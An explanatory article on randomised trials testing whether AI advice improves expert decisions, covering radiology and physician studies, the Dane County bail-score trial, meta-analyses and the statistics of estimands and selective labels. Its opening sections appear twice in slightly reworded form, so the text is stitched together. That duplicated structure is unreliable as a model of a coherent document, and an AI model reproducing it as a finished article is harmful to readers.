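# Randomised trials of whether AI assistance improves or harms expert decisions

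## What these trials measure

A randomised trial of AI assistance measures whether experts decide better or worse when an AI advises them. Researchers randomly choose the decisions for which radiologists, physicians, judges or other experts see the AI's output, then compare how often the experts are right with and without it. A case is one item that an expert decides, such as an X-ray, a patient or a defendant. An expert who sees the AI's output is assisted, and one who doesn't is unaided. The expert makes the final decision either way, and researchers score that decision.

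Much real use of AI follows this pattern. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, note that clinical AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration typically support a decision rather than make it. Some courts give judges a risk score and leave them free to disregard it. People who set up such arrangements, or write rules that require a human to sign off, usually assume that a person with good advice and the final say will use what is right in the advice and catch what is wrong. This assumption can be wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking.

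### An invented example

Suppose that 24 radiologists each check 120 chest X-rays for a disease that 60 of the patients have. On average, the radiologists are right on 75% of the X-rays unaided and 80.5% when they see an AI's answer. The AI alone is right on 85%. Assisted minus unaided accuracy is therefore 5.5 percentage points. This difference is the most common estimand in these trials, meaning the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate.

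Accuracy, the share of cases the expert gets right, counts two kinds of mistake together. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the expert calls diseased. If the average unaided radiologist finds the disease in 42 of the 60 patients who have it, sensitivity is 70%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the expert clears, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The radiologist is therefore right on 90 of the 120 patients, the 75% above. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If only 12 of the 120 had the disease, a radiologist with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right on 79%.

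Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how readily someone diagnoses disease from an X-ray. A radiologist who does so on slight suspicion gains sensitivity and loses specificity without getting any better at telling who has the disease. Researchers can get around this by asking for a probability of disease instead of a yes or no. Each cut-off on the probability scale then gives one sensitivity and one specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) across these cut-offs.

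The area under that curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly drawn diseased case gets a higher probability than a randomly drawn healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the unaided radiologists have an AUC of 0.83, the average radiologist correctly ranks about 2,990 of the 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy X-ray. Both kinds of measure are useful because advice may make experts more willing to diagnose disease, so that they find more of it and raise more false alarms, without changing the AUC.

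### Why the AI's own score does not settle the matter

The AI's 85% comes from running it on the X-rays and marking its answers, which is how developers usually test a new system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that such figures measure how the system performs alone and do not show what would happen if a person received its output. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, also say that benchmarks alone predict real effects poorly.

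In the example, the same AI could leave a radiologist's score anywhere from 64% to 96%, if the radiologists' own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would then be right 75% of the time both on the 102 X-rays that the AI gets right and on the 18 that it gets wrong. A radiologist who ignores the AI would score 75%, and one who always copies it would score 85%. Copying it only when it is right would give 96%, and copying it only when it is wrong would give 64%. The 80.5% could arise if correct advice raises the radiologists' accuracy from 75% to 85% on the 102 X-rays, while wrong advice lowers it from 75% to 55% on the other 18 (0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 55 = 80.5).

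In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six written patient histories. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has long since superseded, had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources had 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 by itself had a median score of 92%.

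A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with physicians who had first taken a course on using such models. They averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points, though the model alone did better still. The model beat its users by a smaller margin than in the earlier trial, where the standalone score was very high but physicians gained almost nothing. The trials differed in their cases, training and physicians, and it is hard to say which mattered most. The unaided scores, 74% in the earlier trial and 42.6% in Pakistan, suggest that the physicians in Pakistan had far more room to improve.

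Experts can lose the value of good advice, or suffer from bad advice, in at least three ways.

Experts may ignore the AI's advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person goes free on a signed promise to return or has to deposit cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial there of the Public Safety Assessment, a set of algorithmic risk scores that comes with a bail recommendation. The judge required no cash in 705 of 943 hearings without the scores and in 705 of 948 hearings with them.

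Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the same trial further. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of hearings when the judge had not seen it and in about 75% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not change the rate of wrong decisions. It may have been better that the judge did not follow the recommendations more closely, since decisions based on them alone tended to be worse than the judge's.

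Experts also differ in how far they defer to AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% at first and 12% by the second year. The study was observational, and we cannot tell from the falling rejection rate whether diagnoses improved.

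**Experts may follow the AI's errors.** Automation bias is following an AI's advice more than its accuracy warrants. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, even though only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups had access to an AI, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice relative to good advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better without any.

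*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much steeper drop among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers simulated the AI and made its first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust.

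**Experts may combine the AI's advice badly with what they already know.** Suppose a patient's odds of disease are even before anyone considers the X-ray or the patient's history. A shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, and the history divides them by four. The odds are now 3 to 4, so the radiologist should say "no disease". Then the AI, which has seen only the X-ray, reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease because of the same shadow. Both have read the image correctly, but a radiologist who treats the AI's report as fresh evidence counts the shadow twice, arrives at odds of 9 to 4, and changes a sound decision.

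In Kong, Lyu and colleagues' model (*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, 2026), a person who gives the AI full weight and overlooks the evidence they share with it can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable. This can happen once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues tested AI assistance in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI, an image model from 2019, had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when they confidently ruled out a disease and hurt when they were uncertain. The explanation that best fits the data is that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent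 of their own readings, although both were based on the same image. The model is now old, but I would not expect a newer one to stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, because the error lies in how they use the predictions.

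## What these trials measure

Randomised trials of AI assistance measure whether trained people make better or worse decisions when an AI advises them. Researchers randomly choose which decisions radiologists, physicians, judges or other experts make with the AI's output and which they make without it, then compare how often the experts are right. Each item an expert decides on, such as an X-ray, a patient or a defendant, is called a case. Experts who have the AI's output are called assisted, and those who don't are called unaided. The expert always makes the final decision, and researchers score that decision.

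Much real use of AI follows this pattern. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, note that clinical AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration typically support decisions rather than make them. Some courts give judges a risk score and leave them free to disregard it. People who set up such arrangements, or who require a human to sign off, usually assume that a person with good advice and the final say will use what is right in the advice and catch what is wrong, but this assumption can fail. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking.

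### An invented example

Suppose that 24 radiologists judge whether a certain disease is present in each of 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients who have it. Unaided, the radiologists are right on 75% of the X-rays on average. The AI alone is right on 85%. Radiologists who see the AI's answer are right on 80.5% on average. The difference between assisted and unaided accuracy, here 5.5 percentage points, is the trial's estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity a trial is designed to estimate.

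Accuracy, the share of cases that the expert gets right, counts two kinds of mistake together. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the expert calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the expert clears. If the average unaided radiologist finds the disease in 42 of the 60 patients who have it and clears 48 of the 60 who don't, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 80%. The radiologist is then right on 90 of 120 cases, the 75% above. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If only 12 of the 120 had the disease, the same radiologist with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right on 79%.

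Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how readily someone reports disease on an X-ray. A radiologist who does so at the slightest suspicion gains sensitivity and loses specificity without getting any better at telling who has the disease. Researchers can address this by asking for a probability of disease instead of a yes or no. Each cut-off for that probability then gives one sensitivity and one specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) across all the cut-offs.

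The area under that curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly drawn diseased case gets a higher probability than a randomly drawn healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the unaided radiologists have an AUC of 0.83, the average radiologist correctly ranks about 2,990 of the 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy X-ray. Both kinds of measure are useful because advice may only make experts readier to call disease, so that they find more of it and raise more false alarms while the AUC stays the same.

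### Why the AI's own score does not settle the matter

The AI's 85% comes from running it on the X-rays and marking its answers, which is how developers generally test a new system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that such figures measure how a system performs alone and don't show what would happen if a person received its output. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) also say in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that benchmarks alone predict real effects poorly.

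In the example, radiologists using the same AI could score anywhere from 64% to 96%, depending on when they follow it. This assumes that their own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so that without help they are right 75% of the time both on the 102 X-rays that the AI gets right and on the 18 that it gets wrong. A radiologist who ignores the AI stays at 75%, and one who always copies it scores 85%. One who follows it only when it is right scores 96%, and one who follows it only when it is wrong scores 64%. The 80.5% could arise if correct advice raises the radiologists' accuracy from 75% to 85% on the 102 X-rays and wrong advice lowers it from 75% to 55% on the other 18 (0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 55 = 80.5).

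Two trials with physicians show the same thing with real data. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six written patient histories. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI has long since replaced, had a median score of 92% by itself. Physicians with access to it had a median of 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources had 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

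A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with physicians who had first been trained to use such models. They averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points, though the model alone did better still. In both trials the model was far ahead of its users, but it brought almost no gain in the earlier trial and a very large one in Pakistan. The cases, training and physicians all differed, and it is hard to say which mattered most. The physicians in Pakistan seem to have had far more room to improve, since they scored 42.6% without a model, compared with 74% in the earlier trial.

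AI assistance sometimes fails because the expert ignores the advice. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person goes free on a signed promise to return or has to deposit cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a set of algorithmic risk scores with a bail recommendation. The judge asked for no cash in 705 of 943 hearings without the scores and in 705 of 948 hearings with them.

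In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of hearings when the judge had not seen it and in about 75% when the judge had. The rate of wrong decisions did not change. Following the recommendations more closely might have made the decisions worse, since the recommendations by themselves tended to do worse than the judge.

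Experts also differ in how far they defer to AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% at first and 12% by the second year. The study was observational, and we can't tell from the falling rejection rate whether the diagnoses got better.

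Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people follow an AI's advice more than its accuracy warrants. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors, even though only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice relative to good advice, not whether the physicians would have done better without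 AI.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much steeper drop among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers simulated the AI and made its first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust.

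Less obviously, experts may combine the advice badly with what they already know. For example, a patient's odds of disease might be even before anyone has looked. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by three, and the patient's history divides them by four. The odds are now 3 to 4, so the radiologist should say "no disease". Then the AI, which has processed only the X-ray, reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease because of the same shadow. Although both read the image correctly, a radiologist who treats the AI's report as new evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplies the odds by three again to get 9 to 4, and reverses a sound decision.

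*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who gives the AI full weight and overlooks the overlap between its evidence and their own. In the model, once more than half of the AI's evidence is evidence the person already had, the person can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable.

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 radiologists, using a 2019 image model that had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when they gave a disease a very low probability and hurt when they were uncertain. The explanation that best fits the data is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also double-counted evidence,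 treating its reading as independent of their own although both came from the same image. A newer model would not by itself fix the double counting, because that error lies in how the radiologists combine the two readings.

### Two decisions, one of them unseen

An AI helped a radiologist with a particular X-ray if her decision with its advice was better than the one she would have made on the same X-ray without it. Statisticians call these two decisions potential outcomes, and Ben-Michael and colleagues trace the framework to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Y(1) is 1 if she is right with the AI and 0 if she is wrong, and Y(0) is defined the same way for her decision without it. The effect of the AI on that decision is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the AI prevents a mistake, −1 if it causes one, and 0 if she would have been right both times or wrong both times.

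An expert can make her first decision on a case with AI or without it, but not both. Asking her to decide twice only partly solves this problem. In the experiment behind *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered each of 16 questions unaided, then saw a model's answer and kept or revised their own. By the second decision, they had already committed to an answer and were reconsidering it. No group reconsidered without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's answer from the effect of a second look.

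Researchers also cannot measure the AI's effect by letting radiologists choose when to consult it and comparing the X-rays where they did with those where they did not. Radiologists would probably consult it on the hard ones, so assisted decisions would look worse than unaided ones even if the AI helped every time.

Random assignment solves the problem for averages, though not for any single decision. Suppose that a coin toss, or a computer's version of one, decides for each reading whether the radiologist sees the AI. The toss has no connection with how hard the X-ray is or how good the radiologist is, so the unaided readings are a fair sample of how all the readings would have gone without the AI, and the assisted readings are a fair sample of how all would have gone with it. With Z = 1 for assisted and Z = 0 for unaided readings, and Y for the result that the researchers actually see:

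average of Y(1) − Y(0) = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0) = expected average of Y where Z = 1 − expected average of Y where Z = 0

The first step is arithmetic. The second holds because Z was assigned at random. In any actual trial the two samples will still differ somewhat by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the numbers of experts and cases grow. The Dane County trial used case numbers instead of a coin toss. The judge got the risk scores only if the last digit was even. A court employee gave out the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not influence them.

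The average effect can be the same whether the AI changes few readings or many. The 5.5 points in the X-ray example are the share of readings that the AI corrected minus the share that it made wrong. The AI could have corrected 8.5% and made 3% wrong, or corrected 15.5% and made 10% wrong. The method also assumes that each reading has only two potential outcomes, one with the AI and one without. If seeing the AI on one X-ray changes how a radiologist reads the next, each reading has many more potential outcomes.

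### How common such trials are

Wang and Baiocchi searched papers from January 2023 to June 2026 for trials that compared assisted with unaided decisions and left the final decision to a human. They counted 274 in 246 papers, of which 149 were in medicine. Most of the trials, 206, used a laboratory task or written cases, and the other 68 ran in the field. The median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each, so the invented trial, with 24 radiologists and 120 X-rays, has fewer people and more cases than is typical. Only 51 of the trials measured how the effect changes as people get used to the AI.

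The figure of 274 is best read as a rough count. In 21 of the trials, everyone decided first without the AI and then with it, and Wang and Baiocchi say that these involved no randomisation. The participants include laypeople as well as experts. The search and screening relied on Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, and a single human reviewer checked the extracted data, correcting the type of design 95 times.

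Whoever plans such a trial, or reads the results of one, has these parts to examine:

1. the comparison, that is, which of the expert, the AI and the two together the trial sets side by side
2. the cases, and the reference standard, which is the answer that counts as correct
3. the baseline round, a set of cases that the experts decide without AI before any AI condition begins
4. the random assignment of experts or cases to arms, the groups that share a condition
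5. the order of the cases, when each expert works both with and without AI
6. repeated exposure, since experts may treat the AI's hundredth answer differently from its first
7. the number of experts and the number of cases
8. the inference from the measured difference to other experts and other cases
9. the setting, if the trial moves out of the laboratory and into working practice

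## Comparing the expert, the AI and the two together

In the invented trial, the radiologists improve from 75% to 80.5% with the AI's help, but they remain 4.5 points below the 85% that the AI reaches alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for cases where the assisted expert beats the unaided expert, and "synergy" for cases where the assisted expert beats both the unaided expert and the AI alone. The example has augmentation but no synergy, so "AI helps radiologists" and "radiologists drag down the AI" are both fair headlines.

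Augmentation is the relevant comparison when the law, professional rules or safety require a human to decide. The hospital then chooses only whether to show its radiologists the AI's answers, and doing so gives each radiologist about 6.6 more correct readings over the 120 X-rays. Synergy matters when the hospital could also leave the reading to the AI. The AI alone gets 102 X-rays right and the average assisted radiologist gets 96.6, so keeping the radiologist means 5.4 fewer correct readings and needs some other justification, such as accountability or a difference in which mistakes the AI and the radiologist make.

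The pair should be compared with the human alone as well as with the AI alone, because sometimes the human is the stronger of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which online workers classified photographs of birds. The workers alone were right on 81%, the AI on 73% and the two together on 90%. The pair beat the AI by 17 points, but the synergy is only 9 points, the gain over the workers alone. The same experimenters used the same design, with an equally accurate AI, for spotting fake hotel reviews. The workers alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. This is a large augmentation, 14 points over the workers alone, but the pair did 4 points worse than the AI alone.

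The test for synergy is also slightly biased against the pair, because it compares them with the higher of two measured scores, which is often inflated by chance. Suppose the experts and the AI would each be right 80% of the time in the long run, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The higher score would then average about 81.7%, so a pair whose true accuracy was also 80% would, on average, seem to fall short. This bias hardly matters when one side leads by ten points, as the AI does in the example.

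### What the pooled experiments found

Meta-analyses combine experiments that used different scoring scales, so they need a common unit, such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 is a gain of half a standard deviation.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI systems older than today's generative models. They included only experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

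The second average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the human and the AI when the human alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed the human (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to follow it, but their data do not test this hypothesis. A simpler mechanism may explain part of the pattern. When the AI is much more accurate than the human, most ways of overruling it reduce accuracy.

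The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, at least in the published experiments.

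However, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a score for the AI alone, which is needed to measure synergy, so the two averages come from partly different experiments. AI agents also searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

In both analyses, results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular hospital or court. Their findings on some of the reasons for this variation differ. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains in the 2026 one. In the 2026 data, results were also better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

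Many of the people in these experiments were students or online workers. For physicians using language models, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) reports a g of 0.20 across 15 studies with 498 physicians. An update covering 42 studies up to June 2026 found a gain of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If physicians' scores follow a bell curve, that gain would put the average physician above about 59% of unaided colleagues. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The estimate compares physicians using a model with unaided physicians, but not with the model alone, which outscored the physicians who used it in both physician trials described earlier.

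The evidence on cancer imaging has the same gap. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies from before March 2024 in which several clinicians, mostly radiologists, read scans with and without AI. In the 23 studies they could pool, sensitivity was 67% without AI and 79% with it, and specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. They report that the overall difference was not statistically significant.

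That is weaker evidence against a benefit than it sounds. In most of the studies, the same readers judged the same scans with and without AI, which allows a precise comparison within each reader. But only two studies published the information Zhao and colleagues needed to use that pairing, so the reviewers had to pool the assisted and unaided results separately. They also had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies, mainly because of the order in which readers saw the scans with and without AI.

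*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and found that AI advice has changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only a little, if at all. Measuring whether those decisions improved raises a problem that the X-ray trial doesn't have.

### When the decision hides the right answer

The researchers in the invented trial know which of the 120 patients have the disease, whatever the radiologists say. Researchers studying bail decisions lack this information for defendants the judge jails. A defendant held until trial cannot skip a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have turned up if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

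In the Dane County trial, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. The assessment gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A formula turns these into a recommendation of either a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return) or cash bail. Staff gave the judge a printout of the results only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account, and sometimes also heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

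Ben-Michael and colleagues define a right decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond, which they treat as the baseline decision. If he would commit a new crime, cash bail is right and a signature bond is too lenient. Otherwise, the signature bond is right and cash bail is needlessly harsh. The counts below come from Imai and colleagues, who analysed the trial's first year of hearings.

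| Judge's decision and what followed | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime (too lenient) | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (right) | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail (right or needlessly harsh, nobody knows which) | 238 | 243 |
| All hearings | 943 | 948 |

The errors in the third row can't be counted directly, because we don't know what these defendants would have done on a signature bond. Some defendants pay the bail and go free, and 53 of the 238 in the first column did commit a new crime, but they did so under cash bail. The judge's error rate without the scores could therefore lie anywhere from 22.4%, if all 238 bail decisions were right, to 47.6%, if all of them were unnecessary.

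The difference between the two arms is a different matter, and Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can pin it down. Take the people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. In each arm the judge has split them into two groups:

share who would commit no new crime = share rightly given a signature bond + share needlessly given cash bail

Random assignment makes the rightly released share and the needless cash bail share add up to the same total in both arms, apart from chance. If the scores raise the first share, they must therefore lower the second by the same amount, even though nobody can observe the second. The rightly released share rose from 494 of 943 (52.39%) to 503 of 948 (53.06%), so needless cash bail fell by 0.67 percentage points. The too-lenient share, which can be observed directly, fell from 22.38% to 21.31%, or 1.07 points. In total, wrong decisions fell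 by 1.74 points with the scores.

The sum treats both mistakes as equally bad. A reader who disagrees can multiply the change in needless bail by a weight *c*, the harm of one needless cash bail relative to one release that ends in a new crime:

change in harm = change in too-lenient share + *c* × change in needlessly harsh share

The 1.74-point difference could easily be due to chance. A simple 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from 9.0 points fewer wrong decisions to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, also found no significant change when they looked at new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. The trial therefore had no detectable effect, but on the raw counts it could have missed a benefit as large as the 5.5 points in the X-ray example.

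The method requires two conditions besides random assignment. First, a judge's decision in one case must not depend on which earlier cases came with scores, which would be a form of interference. Second, the scores must not affect what defendants do except through the decision that the researchers record. If a judge told a defendant that the computer predicted he would be back in court, and the remark changed his behaviour, the calculation would fail.

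It could also fail in a more plausible way. The judge could order supervision too, and the recommendation covered the level of supervision as well as bail, but the analysis counts only the choice between signature bond and cash bail. If the scores led to closer supervision, and supervision prevented crimes, the too-lenient share would fall even if the bail decisions were no better.

The definition of a right decision has a further limit, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. It considers only what the defendant would do on a signature bond, not under cash bail, so accuracy in this sense measures how well the judge predicts crime rather than how much crime the judge prevents. A judge who demands bail from someone who commits the crime regardless gets full credit, and this may be common. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), who summarise the trial's final results in *Randomized Control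 Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, estimate that the bail decision changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. By the counts above, at least 22% would commit a new crime on a signature bond, so most of them would probably do so under cash bail too.

### The recommendation on its own

No arm of the trial let the recommendation decide. Researchers still know what it was in every case, including those where the judge never saw it, and can set it against the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give these counts:

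| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The table shows that the judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it but gave the same number of signature bonds, because the scores moved decisions in both directions and the shifts cancelled out. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge demanded cash in 14.9% of cases without the scores and 11.4% with them. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge demanded cash in 43.3% of cases without the scores and 51.6% with them.

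In the "without scores" column, the unaided judge and the recommendation agree in 659 hearings. They are both right or both wrong in these, so these hearings don't affect the difference between their error rates. In another 195, the judge gave a signature bond where the recommendation was cash, and the defendant's later conduct shows which was right. In the remaining 89, the judge demanded cash where the recommendation was a signature bond, and the trial doesn't show whether these defendants would have committed crimes on a signature bond. The judge could have been right in anywhere from none to all of these 89 cases, with the recommendation right in the rest, so the trial can only bound the difference between the two error rates. With these counts alone, the bounds are 2 × 89/943, or about 19 percentage points, apart.

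The arm in which the judge saw the scores narrows the range. Only 70 of its 948 defendants got cash bail despite a recommendation of a signature bond, so researchers can see the outcomes of more people who were recommended for one. Both arms are random samples of the same population, so what researchers learn from one applies to the other. This brings the bounds to within about 15 points of each other. The bounds would be equal if the judge never demanded cash bail against such a recommendation.

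Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation alone would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, but they found no clear difference in how often the two were too lenient. Which is better overall therefore depends on the weight *c*. For new crimes, the judge is clearly better if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a crime. For violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds the data don't show which is better, and the recommendation was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. The evidence that the recommendation is less accurate than the judge is therefore strong for needless bail, but weaker for new crimes overall if both mistakes count equally.

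The same calculation works for an AI that played no part in the trial, as long as researchers can work out what it would have advised. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and found that it was also harsher than the judge, though that result is now dated. The model received only the inputs to the risk scores, while the judge also had the police account and anything the lawyers added, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in information.

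Whether to show a judge the scores at all is a separate choice, and it could differ from case to case. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best simple rule, which was to show the scores only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks. Even this rule would have cut wrong decisions by one percentage point.

### The final results, and what one judge leaves open

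Those analyses use interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The final results from Griffin and colleagues are consistent with them. The scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the scores were available and 58% when they were not. Of all defendants, 28% committed a new crime with the scores available and 27% without, a difference easily explained by chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

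Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, and bail did little to change defendants' behaviour. If a decision has almost no effect on the outcome, as in the second case, even a perfect AI's advice can't improve the outcome, and a trial that counts only crimes will show a failure.

The county acted without waiting for any of this. In December 2019, when the two-year follow-up had barely begun, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

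Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the same judge made the decisions in both arms. Griffin and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the county's title for the officers who hold these hearings, so more than one person may have decided cases over the full thirty months, but their summary pools everyone's decisions. With one judge in both arms, differences in temperament or experience can't be mistaken for an effect of the scores, but the result applies only to that judge.

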